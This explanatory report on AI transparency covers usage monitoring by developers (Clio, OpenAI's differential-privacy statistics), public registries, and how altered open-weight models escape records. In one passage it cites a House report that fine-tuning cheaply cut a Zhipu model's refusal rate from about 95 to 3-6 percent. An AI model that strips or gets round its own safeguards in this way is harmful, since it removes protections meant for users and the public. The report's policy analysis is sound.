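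A company's ranking can depend as much on which model is assessed as on which index is used. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have downloadable weights and scored 7 on the Openness Index, ahead of Llama 4. The Stanford index assessed OpenAI on o3, which is closed. Similarly, Mistral came third from last in the Stanford index with a closed model, but its open Mistral Large 3 scored 7 on the Openness Index.

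The AI Agent Index, by a group of academic researchers, covers AI agents, which the other scorecards mostly miss. Agents are systems that can carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser. The 2025 edition documents 30 of them, including what each can do without human approval and what safety testing its developer has published. The index gives no overall score, so it has no ranking to compare with the others. It is useful because an agent can have risks that its underlying model does not, and a developer may disclose plenty about a model but very little about an agent built on it.

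The Stanford index and the Openness Index rate many developers differently, but both find that training data is among the things developers disclose least. Of the 14 models, only K2 Think and Olmo 3 earned any points on the Openness Index for the data used in their main training. Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 Haiku both scored zero for this data, although their developers take very different approaches to openness.

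## What does private monitoring see that public records do not?

Companies that run AI models can see what people ask, when they ask it and which model answers. Public registries record none of this, and most developers in the Stanford index disclosed very little of it. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish regular statistics from their users' conversations, so the public knows much more than it used to about what people do with chatbots. But the companies choose what to measure and publish mostly percentages and rankings, so outsiders still can't work out from these statistics how many people in one country use a particular model for medical advice, for example.

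### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

Developers have difficulty studying their users' conversations because the conversations contain private information and staff could never read millions of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system Anthropic built to address both problems and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. AI models read the conversations, and analysts see only combined results.

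1. A model notes the main features of the conversation, such as its topic and language. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so the topic might become "asks whether a food is safe with a medicine".
2. Another model converts each topic into a list of numbers, with similar topics getting similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts the conversations into groups, called clusters.
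3. Clio drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The number of accounts matters because one person who asked about grapefruit a hundred times could otherwise form a cluster alone.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
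6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49, so expense is a weak reason for a developer not to know what its users do.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing, though real conversations are probably messier. In a privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that layered protections like Clio's are not enough to guarantee users' privacy.

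Clio's privacy rules also limit what it can find. A single attempt to plan a serious crime would be dropped in the third step because it is too rare to form a cluster. The logs end with the conversation, so Anthropic can't see what happens afterward, such as whether the woman's mother ate the grapefruit.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. In one case, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

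Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's automatic misuse detectors. The detectors wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a cluster about "unconstrained" roleplay on sensitive themes, a kind of figure that outsiders rarely see.

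### What Anthropic reports about Claude

Anthropic publishes its main usage statistics in the Economic Index. Earlier editions used conversations from a single week. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a small share of conversations every day, which let its researchers study usage by the hour. The sample covered the Claude chat app, Cowork (a product for longer tasks), the programming tool Claude Code, and requests that customers send directly to Anthropic's API.

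On weekdays, about 35 percent of conversations in chat and Cowork were personal. At weekends, the share rose to just under half, with more medical questions, emotional support and investment advice. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Around the American tax deadline in April, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

The researchers also sorted conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 categories. Explanations made up 17 percent, documents and reports 15 percent, and guidance 11 percent. Anthropic can also see which model produced each answer. Opus, its more capable model line, handled 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of conversations in chat and Cowork. China's registry lists several DeepSeek versions under one name, so it cannot show this kind of difference.

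Because usage logs don't record people's opinions, Anthropic also ran a survey and linked the answers to respondents' use of Claude. The researchers examined up to 20 sessions from each of about 9,700 people. Respondents who handed whole tasks to Claude more often were also more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. This is weak evidence about workers in general, because only 12 percent of the linked respondents were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American employees. The researchers also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions.

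The public gets these results much later than Anthropic does. Anthropic can follow usage hour by hour, but in mid-November 2026 the last update listed on its public dashboard for the Index was 26 June.

Anthropic can answer a narrower question quickly when it chooses to. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), it analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. Requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002 percent. Even if the whole sample had been American, that would be about five conversations, too few for a reliable estimate. The announcement doesn't give the total, so readers can't convert these percentages into numbers of people.

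### What OpenAI reports about ChatGPT

OpenAI's largest study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025), sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and AI models then classified each message, using some of the earlier conversation as context. The researchers did not read any messages.

| | Anthropic's Economic Index, June 2026 | OpenAI's study, September 2025 |
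|---|---|---|
| What the models classify | Whole conversations | Single messages |
| Period | Daily samples, including April and May 2026 | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Products | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and Anthropic's own programming interface | ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans |
| Main gaps | Claude models that customers reach through other companies' platforms | Business plans, users who hadn't logged in, under-18s, people who opted out of model training, deleted conversations, banned accounts |
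| Personal use | 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays, nearly 50 percent at weekends | 73 percent of messages in June 2025 |

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI reported total usage in this study. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the number of messages per day rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion, and the share unrelated to work grew from 53 to 73 percent. Nearly 80 percent of messages fell into three categories: practical guidance, seeking information and writing.

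Researchers can use logs to correct impressions formed from other evidence. An analysis of posts on sites such as Reddit had ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. They think the earlier analysis was unrepresentative, which seems likely, since people are more inclined to post about an unusual conversation than about a rewritten email. Even so, 1.9 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025 was about 50 million messages a day.

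Leaving out banned accounts makes little difference to an estimate of how often people ask for help with writing, but it makes the sample much less useful for measuring fraud or other misuse, because the worst offenders are the most likely to be missing. Excluding teenagers who give their age rules out any conclusion about how children use ChatGPT.

The two companies' results are also hard to compare. Programming accounted for 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages and, in an earlier Anthropic study, 33 percent of Claude conversations, but the Claude figure covered only work-related conversations while the ChatGPT figure covered all messages. Chatterji and colleagues think the two products also attract different users, but nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each difference without applying one method to both sets of logs.

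OpenAI now regularly updates its statistics in *Signals individual data*. The October 2026 version covers messages up to September from the plans that individuals use. It excludes Codex (OpenAI's programming tool) and business accounts, which have their own dataset. It ranks countries by messages per person but does not give the number of messages or users, so readers cannot tell whether the gap between two countries is 1 percent or 50 percent.

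In August, OpenAI began publishing what people in each country use ChatGPT for. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), creating, analysing or finding images and other media accounted for 7.8 percent of messages worldwide and more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia. The company had usage rankings for 144 countries and media shares for 126. China's registry and the EU's planned database have nothing comparable.

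OpenAI protects users partly by publishing less exact figures. In the method for the first version of the data, OpenAI describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month. The company adds random noise to the counts before turning them into percentages, following a technique called differential privacy. For any possible published result, the method guarantees that

P(result with a given message) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

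OpenAI set ε to 2 and δ to one divided by the number of messages its sampled users sent in the period. Since e² is about 7.4, including a single message can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, plus a tiny allowance of δ. This makes it hard to learn from the statistics whether a particular message was in the data. The guarantee applies to each message, so it is weaker for someone who sent hundreds.

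### Letting outsiders choose the questions

A company that studies its own users can avoid awkward subjects without falsifying anything. For instance, OpenAI's summary of its 2025 study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, emphasises the product's economic value and its growth in poorer countries. Those are reasonable subjects, but a consumer group might have started with how often ChatGPT gives bad financial advice.

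In the spring, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies of Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Each used Clio to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the results only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and details that could help people break its rules. The researchers could publish findings inconvenient for the company.

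The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. A regulator would want to know this, although the result depends on how Claude interpreted "consequential".

The wording of questions was a general problem with Clio. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results needed a privacy review. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check Claude's answers against the original text. But people use the chatbot in WildChat more casually than Claude,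 and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic.

The three partner groups depended on Anthropic for access as well as data. Anthropic chose them, found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and hasn't decided whether it can expand the programme.

Even Anthropic can't see everything its customers do. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), until Anthropic finishes a system that stores logs in customers' own cloud accounts, eligible businesses can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping any of their data. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers in industries including healthcare, finance and law. A wrong answer in these industries could do serious harm, so some of the most important uses may be among the least visible. Anthropic also warns that, without monitoring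 traffic, it is hard to detect attackers using a customer's stolen password.

### Gateways and traffic estimates

Some companies can compare models from several developers because they route users' requests to those models. OpenRouter, for example, can count the tokens that each model processes in the same way for every developer, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can do. But it sees only the requests that customers send through it, so its figures exclude someone using the ChatGPT app, a bank that contracts directly with a developer, or a laboratory running Qwen on its own computers.

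Token counts also give some uses much more weight than others. In Anthropic's data on work-related conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth of the median. One app therefore counts as much as about 15 explanations. A model popular with programmers could lead a ranking by tokens even if far more people used another model for short questions.

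Stein and colleagues note that independent researchers, who lack access to companies' logs, have also used SimilarWeb's estimates of website visits. Estimates that Chatterji and colleagues cite suggest that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025. These estimates are useful for comparing the size of the two consumer services, but they don't show what visitors asked or which model answered, and they miss people who use Claude through another company's product.

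### What governments learn in confidence

Developers must give documents and incident reports to the EU's AI Office and California. Governments also learn about models by testing them. The American and British government testing institutes have voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release.

These arrangements give officials information about how companies build models, what dangers they have found and what has gone badly wrong. None of them is designed to show how many people use a model or what they use it for. Stein and colleagues suggest that the two institutes could extend their agreements to cover data from after a model's release. They warn that voluntary cooperation depends on goodwill, so the companies that supply the most information may not be typical.

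Governments already have ways to require such figures in other industries. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics compel businesses to answer surveys. The EU's Digital Services Act has rules for online platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU, and officials need user counts to apply them. Either approach could work for chatbots, although a user count would not show what people use them for.

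Very little of what officials learn in confidence reaches the public. Until California publishes its first annual report in January 2027, for example, Californians can't find out from the state how many critical incidents there have been.

### The four sources compared

| | Public registries | Transparency indices | Company monitoring | Confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Names, owners and purposes; rarely versions, never numbers of users | Answers on 100 subjects, many of them policies | Individual requests, with the time, account and model | Training details, test results and incidents |
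| Speed | Every two months for China's lists | About a year or more between editions | Within hours for the company, often months for the public | From 24 hours to 15 days for incidents in California; other documents on request |
| Coverage | Whatever the law names, if companies comply | One main model from each of 13 companies | One company's own channels | Developers above legal thresholds, and volunteers |
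| Comparability between firms | Good, because everyone fills in the same form | Good within one edition | Poor, because each company has its own categories | Good if officials prescribe a form |
| Incentive to mislead | Describe a system so that it avoids stricter duties | Write answers that earn points | Publish flattering results and leave out others | Play down dangers that could lead to fines or restrictions |
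| Who can act on it | Officials, and people looking for the company responsible | Customers, journalists and lawmakers | The company, immediately | Officials with legal powers |

Companies have little reason to mislead themselves, so their internal data is more trustworthy than what they choose to publish. A developer that underestimates fraud on its own service will lose money and perhaps customers, whereas publishing a low estimate may attract customers.

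### One question put to all four

Suppose a French health official wants to know how many people in France use GPT-6 Astra for medical advice. She needs a count of users broken down by country, model and purpose.

Public records in the EU can identify only the model and, roughly, the country, because the form for OpenAI's training summary has a field for the date GPT-6 Astra reached the EU market. Neither the planned EU database nor China's registry would show an official even roughly how many patients had used a medical assistant.

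The French official would learn from the Stanford index mainly that the information is missing, since OpenAI earned only one of the five points for usage data. That score was also for an older model, o3.

OpenAI could probably answer most of the question in a few days. It records the country where each user registered and how many messages they send, and its classifier has a label for health, fitness, beauty and self-care. Its researchers could sample French accounts that had used GPT-6 Astra, classify their messages and count the accounts with at least one question about health. They would first have to decide what counts as medical advice. OpenAI's instructions to its classifiers include the example "does ice reduce pimples?", and doctors might disagree about whether answering that is medical advice.

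OpenAI's published data are much less helpful. In the first version of Signals, the company merged the health label into "practical guidance", along with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas. Even a separate figure for health would be a share of messages, which can't be converted directly into a number of people. If French users sent 400 million messages a month and 5 percent concerned health, those 20 million messages could come from one million people sending 20 each or five million sending four each.

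The published sample may also be too small for such a narrow question. If France supplied 3 percent of the 100,000 messages in a month, and 5 percent of those were about health, the health share would be based on only about 150 messages, before OpenAI added any noise.

OpenAI's count would still be incomplete. If a French clinic offered patients an app built on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would see requests from the clinic's account but might not know how many patients had sent them. If the clinic used the model through another company's cloud, that company might hold the logs. SimilarWeb could estimate French visits to ChatGPT's website, and OpenRouter could count the requests its customers sent to GPT-6 Astra, but neither figure would supply the number of patients or the requests sent through the other company's cloud.

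A regulator could do better by asking every company in the chain the same question. The EU's AI Office can request information from OpenAI, though nothing suggests that it has asked for this figure. It would also need answers from hosts and application developers, and a way to avoid double-counting patients who used both ChatGPT and the clinic's app. If the companies supplied the figures in confidence, the official in France might never see them.

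### The dispute over secrecy

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (July 2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued for registries that only governments could read in full. Developers would have to disclose the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models, but would not have to hand over the models or the data files. The registry would need strong protection against hackers because it would hold many companies' secrets in one place.

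They favored confidentiality mainly for commercial reasons. They thought it reasonable to protect some details to encourage innovation, and contrasted their plan with the European Parliament's proposal at the time for a public database of foundation models. Hadfield had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018. But the three also objected to the companies' existing level of secrecy, writing that it was "not democratically legitimate" for only the companies to have this information.

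The proposed registry would not have been completely closed either. Under the proposal, governments would share "other information with the public", but it did not specify what. It would also have made it illegal to use an unregistered model, and customers could obey that rule only if they could check whether a model was registered.

In its 2026 report, the Partnership on AI observed that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly relied on disclosure "behind closed doors". It argued that private disclosure alone could not create the trust and accountability that public information makes possible.

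The two arguments are mostly about different facts. Hadfield and colleagues wanted to keep training methods confidential, but their list of required disclosures didn't include numbers of users, incidents or complaints. The Partnership on AI wants information on those subjects to be public and, in this report, doesn't ask for details that would let a competitor copy a model. A government could follow both recommendations by keeping training methods confidential and publishing figures on use and harm.

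Hadfield and colleagues proposed that developers report known capabilities confidentially, but 12 of the 13 companies in the Stanford index already publish the results of capability tests. Companies have a much better reason to withhold the details of a dangerous ability, such as exactly how a model helped a tester design a weapon, than to withhold a model's score on a mathematics test.

Incident reports also contain details that attackers could use. In a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic shared most categories of misuse but altered or removed those that described how people had got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5 percent of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why. A public incident register could similarly report that an attack had happened, which model it involved and who was harmed, but leave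 out the method.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that developers are reluctant to release usage data because competitors could learn about their customers, an objection that Hadfield and colleagues did not discuss. The objection is weak for worldwide totals, since OpenAI advertises that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, but stronger for a breakdown by country and industry, which a rival could use to decide where to send its sales staff. Stein and colleagues point out that publishing some of this information could benefit the public by increasing competition.

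A statistics office could collect each company's figures in confidence and publish only the national total, as they do for other industries. This would work less well while ChatGPT has most of the users, because the total would come close to revealing its figure. The office could publish broad ranges or wait a year before releasing exact numbers, by which time they would be less useful to competitors.

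Complete confidentiality also makes it easier for companies to put pressure on the regulator. Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have come into conflict with public safety where governments promised such confidentiality for monitoring products after release. If only the company and officials know that a popular model often gives dangerous medical advice, the company can press the officials not to act, and patients won't know to object.

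## Which deployed models appear on no public record, and would a national registry catch them?

A company can deploy an AI model to thousands of people without it appearing on any public record. This is most likely when the company downloads an open-weight model, alters it and sells a product under its own name. Existing registries cover particular markets, uses or very large training runs, and transparency indices cover a few well-known developers. The fullest proposal for a national registry would add some of the largest models but still leave out most altered copies.

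### One altered model, followed through every record

Suppose a company in Denver sells software that summarises and ranks job applications. Its engineers download a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fine-tune it on old applications and run the altered copy on rented servers. Customers in the United States and Germany see only the Denver company's brand.

| Record | Alibaba's original model | The altered copy | The recruitment software |
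|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing lists | Perhaps, through a service that Alibaba offers in China | No, because nobody offers it to the public there | No, for the same reason |
| EU training summaries | The December tracker lists none from Alibaba | Probably not, since light fine-tuning doesn't normally make a company the developer of a new model | No |
| EU database of high-risk systems | No | No | Only if the company launches or significantly redesigns it after the rules apply in December 2027; the entry has no field for Qwen |
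| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No, because a small model is far below the computing threshold | No | No |
| California's AB 2013, on training data | Alibaba should post a summary | The Denver company should post one if its changes are substantial | Only through that summary |
| Government inventories of AI use | Only if an entry happens to name it | Only if an entry happens to name it | Only if a public agency uses it |
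| Stanford's transparency index | Alibaba's score of 26 is for its flagship, Qwen 3 | No | No |

California's training data law is the only one likely to produce a public document about the altered copy. In that document, the Denver company could describe the old job applications but would know little about the data Alibaba used. The summary would be on the company's website, and a rejected applicant would have to think to look for it there.

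If a company downloaded a Qwen model and altered it, Hugging Face would add the download to Qwen's total. It would show the altered copy only if the company uploaded it, which would give the company's work away to competitors.

### What a congressional investigation found

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen want to keep such models out of federal contracts and critical infrastructure. The report covers three companies and calls them "illustrative, not exhaustive", so it can't show how common the practice is. But the committees received documents and briefings from all three, and obtained information that no registry or index records.

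Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models.

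DoorDash said it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains that this count includes only families that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Families that cost less are missing even from the company's answer to Congress.

The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor and most resembles the Denver example. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and sold it under its own name. The public learned of the connection only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models, but no public record would show when it had done so.

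### Why models go missing

Computing thresholds exclude most of the models that people download. A common rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

At about six operations per parameter per token, a model with 10 billion parameters would reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 1,700 trillion tokens. The largest training set McKernon and colleagues found in 2024 had an estimated 16 trillion. Yet models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for most of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. Revenue thresholds, such as New York's $500 million a year, exclude more companies.

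A company that runs open weights on its own machines can also keep its use private, because outsiders can't see which model is on its servers. The House committees found an extreme case in Chinese military procurement records, which describe a project to run models from four developers on a network cut off from the internet.

Altered copies of models are hard to track because making them can be cheap. According to the House report, it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers several criteria for deciding which companies that modify models should be regulated. A threshold based on the extent of the change would miss inexpensive changes to safety features, and companies could stop just below it. Company size is easier to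 measure but is a poor guide to risk.

Distilled models are even harder to trace, because a developer trains them on another model's answers and they need not contain any of its weights. American agencies concluded in September that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. For its index, Stanford asks developers which models theirs derive from, including any "teacher" used for distillation, but it asks few companies and relies on their answers.

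A registry can list a product without recording changes to its version, as with DeepSeek in China's registry. The Denver company could replace its model overnight, and an applicant in Germany might then get a different ranking from software that looked the same.

Developers never release some models. McKernon and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3 was originally a family of eight models, only some of which the company released. California and New York require reports on internal use, but these reports are confidential, even though unreleased models can affect outsiders, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

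AI agents can combine several models in one product. An agent that handles business travel might plan a trip with one model, read receipts with another and send difficult requests to a third. Registries mostly list each product or model separately, without recording which models each product uses. That information can matter a great deal to the company. DoorDash, for example, estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

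Transparency indices also leave out companies that decline to take part, such as Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3 Super is a popular open model. Wan and colleagues don't name Moonshot, whose model Anysphere used, among the companies they contacted.

China doesn't register models for use abroad, and the United States has no federal registry, so Composer 2 could have a Chinese base model and an American seller without either government listing it. This gap affects a large part of the market. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the preceding year, according to the House report.

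### The registry proposed in 2024

McKernon and colleagues propose that each country keep a registry of its most powerful models. Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, whether through a programming interface or as downloadable weights. They wouldn't need a licence or have to pass a safety test. As an example of suitable thresholds, the proposal would cover any model that meets one of these conditions:

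- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens
- it uses at least 10¹² active parameters, the ones that work on each token
- its training took at least 10²³ operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has shown that it can make such work easier

The developer would then fill in the following fields.

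| Subject | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, contacts, the model's trade name, a unique name for each version, release date, whether it is still on the market |
| Openness | Licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data and code |
| Size | Total and active parameters |
| Computing | Operations used for the original training and later changes, accurate to within 10 percent |
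| Training data | Number of tokens, accurate to within 5 percent, and types such as text or video, but not the sources |
| Design and hardware | A general description, including the types of layers in the network |
| Security and testing | How the company protects the model, which tests it ran and the results |
| Use and monitoring | The model's purposes, other major uses the developer knows of, and what it watches for after release |

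To reduce paperwork, developers could register similar versions as one family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable member by, for example, 20 percent in size, computing, training data or a dangerous ability. For smaller changes, the developer would only add the version's name. Even that would improve on the single "DeepSeek" entry in China. But five successive increases of 15 percent would double a model's size, so officials would need to measure each change from the last full entry.

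Developers would check and update their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly updates would put constant pressure on companies and yearly ones would let entries go out of date.

A developer that failed to register would pay a daily fine or a percentage of its annual turnover, but the proposal relies more on customers for enforcement. Businesses would have to check that any model above the thresholds was registered before using it, much as banks have to verify their customers' identities. Most of the registry would be confidential, but a public search page would show whether a model was registered.

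### What the registry would do about the Denver company

The proposal wouldn't affect the Denver company. Its small Qwen model is far below the general thresholds and has no special ability in a dangerous field. The duty to check applies only to models that should be on the registry, so the company could use Qwen without checking.

A much larger base model might not qualify either. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). But many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, or about 5.5 percent. If Kimi K3.1 Pro used the same share, it would have about 165 billion active parameters, a sixth of the parameter threshold. Under the rule of thumb above,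 it would reach the computing threshold only after training on about 100 trillion tokens, which is also the data threshold.

The condition on dangerous abilities would probably catch more open-weight models. According to the House report, Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and an American government institute called it the most capable open-weight model for such work. The minimum of 10²³ operations would also include IBM's Granite 3.0, which took more than five times as many to train. McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that tests of dangerous abilities were not yet reliable, but a registry today could at least use the results governments already have.

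If Moonshot's model did qualify, American officials would have trouble collecting a fine from a company in China with little American revenue. The duty on business users would be more effective, because Airbnb or DoorDash could not legally use the model until Moonshot registered it. If Moonshot refused, the registry would effectively ban American businesses from using the model.

It's less clear who would have to register an altered copy. The proposal counts the original training and any later fine-tuning together, so a lightly changed version of a qualifying model would also be above the threshold. Taken literally, this would require every company that fine-tuned such a model and offered it to the public to register its copy. But the rules on model families seem to be written as if one developer makes all the versions. New York's law seems to avoid the question by excluding lightly altered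 copies.

### Objections to the design

One objection is that a registry would burden companies. McKernon and colleagues reply that developers would mostly report information they already have, and that grouping versions into families would spare them repeated entries. This reply is convincing for the few companies that spend enough to train a model above the thresholds.

The burden on business users is a bigger problem. A business can't tell whether an unregistered model is legal without knowing whether the model exceeds the thresholds, and few developers disclose how much computing they used. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give large customers a contractual guarantee that a model is registered or doesn't need to be. But a company that downloads open weights often has no contract with the developer, as Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress, so businesses would lack the guarantee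 in many of the cases where they most needed it.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. If that pace has continued since they published the proposal in September 2024, developers can now match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about a tenth as many. McKernon and colleagues suggest revising the thresholds regularly and eventually replacing them with tests of what models can do. But lower thresholds could fill the registry with the thousands of low-risk entries that its designers wanted to avoid.

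Supporters of open models have a more basic objection. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run such models, reports that some members think "enforcement becomes pointless" once a developer releases the weights. McKernon and colleagues agree that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, but they see this as a reason to collect information beforehand. They also concede that prosecuting every private user would be a poor use of public money, so the duty to check would mainly restrain businesses. Officials also could not use registration to see where people use an open model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this problem as a subject for further research.

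Regulators might also be unable to use what they receive. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that officials would find descriptions of a model's design hard to interpret or check, and that developers might keep them vague. They want governments to run the registry so that civil servants gain the necessary expertise. They warn against outsourcing, citing the American aviation regulator, which let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft. Building that expertise could take years, but officials would need very little of it to use a list of names, versions and emergency contacts.

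### The gaps that would remain

| Why the model is missing now | What the proposed registry would change |
|---|---|
| Too little computing or revenue | No revenue test, but most small models would stay out |
| Open weights run privately | A qualifying model would appear, but its users would not |
| Altered or distilled copies | Unclear for altered copies; distilled models would need to qualify in their own right |
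| Unannounced versions | Every version of a qualifying model would have a name on the registry, but some would have no details |
| Use only inside the developer | Nothing, since the duty starts with public access |
| Agents built from several models | Some of the models might appear, with no link to the agent |
| Refusal to join an index | Developers of qualifying models could no longer opt out |
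| National borders | Businesses could not use a qualifying foreign model unless its developer registered it |

The House chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", which would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace where they came from. A German employer could learn that the Denver company's software runs on an altered Qwen model, even if Qwen was too small to be in the registry. The list would still depend on the seller to name the model, and Anysphere's customers learned about Kimi from someone other than the company.

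## Who checks whether the disclosures are true?

Usually nobody checks whether the disclosures are true. Officials and researchers mostly check that a document exists and that it answers the questions. Some compare it with other documents, and a few outside groups test the models or read a company's internal evidence, often on terms the company has set. These groups have rarely caught a developer lying outright. More often they have found weak evidence, missing material and claims too vague to test.

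### Five levels of checking

From weakest to strongest, the levels are:

1. **Existence:** someone confirms that the company has filed the entry or published the document.
2. **Completeness:** someone confirms that it answers every question in enough detail.
3. **Consistency:** someone compares the answers with each other and with other documents.
4. **Outside testing:** someone independent tests the model or examines the original evidence.
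5. **Repeated testing:** the tester does this again whenever the model changes.

IBM earned a point in the Stanford index for disclosing that one Granite 3.0 model took 5.66×10²³ operations to train. The point was for giving a figure, so IBM would have earned it even if the figure were wrong. An outsider can check the figure against IBM's other disclosures with the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The model has about 8 billion parameters and IBM reports 12 trillion training tokens, which gives 5.76×10²³ operations, within 2 percent of IBM's figure. An arithmetic error is therefore unlikely. But the parameter and token counts also came from IBM, and only someone with access to its computing logs could confirm the numbers.

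| Record | Highest level reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China's algorithm registry | Completeness | Officials mostly review paperwork |
| China's national filing | Outside testing, once | Officials test a model before approving it, but an update calls only for an in-house assessment |
| EU database of high-risk systems | None yet | Entries are not due in practice until December 2027, and providers will declare their own compliance |
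| EU training summaries | Consistency | The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades them, but without access to the training data |
| California's safety documents | Existence | The law requires no routine check of their contents |
| Government inventories of AI use | Consistency, in the US and the Netherlands | Public auditors compared entries with what agencies told them, and found errors and omissions |
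| Hiroshima Process reports | Existence | The OECD does not verify the answers |
| Stanford's transparency index | Completeness | Two scorers judge each answer and usually agree on whether it is adequate |
| Indices of openness | Outside testing, for weights only | Anyone can confirm that weights are downloadable by downloading them |

No record in the table reaches the level of repeated testing. Even a high level of checking doesn't help the public much if the results stay secret, as they do in China.

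### Testing which model a host is running

The name of an open-weight model is one of the few disclosures that an outsider can test without anyone's permission. A host that advertises Meta's Llama may be running a compressed copy or a different model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the host a set of prompts many times, runs the official weights herself with the same prompts and settings, and works out whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. The test needs many answers because models choose words partly at random, so identical copies often answer the same prompt differently.

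The test scores each pair of answers for similarity by counting the characters that match at the same position. The tester then calculates

difference = average similarity among the official answers + average similarity among the host's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the host is running the official model, its answers resemble the official ones about as much as the official ones resemble each other. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical measure of the difference between the two sets of answers, is then close to zero.

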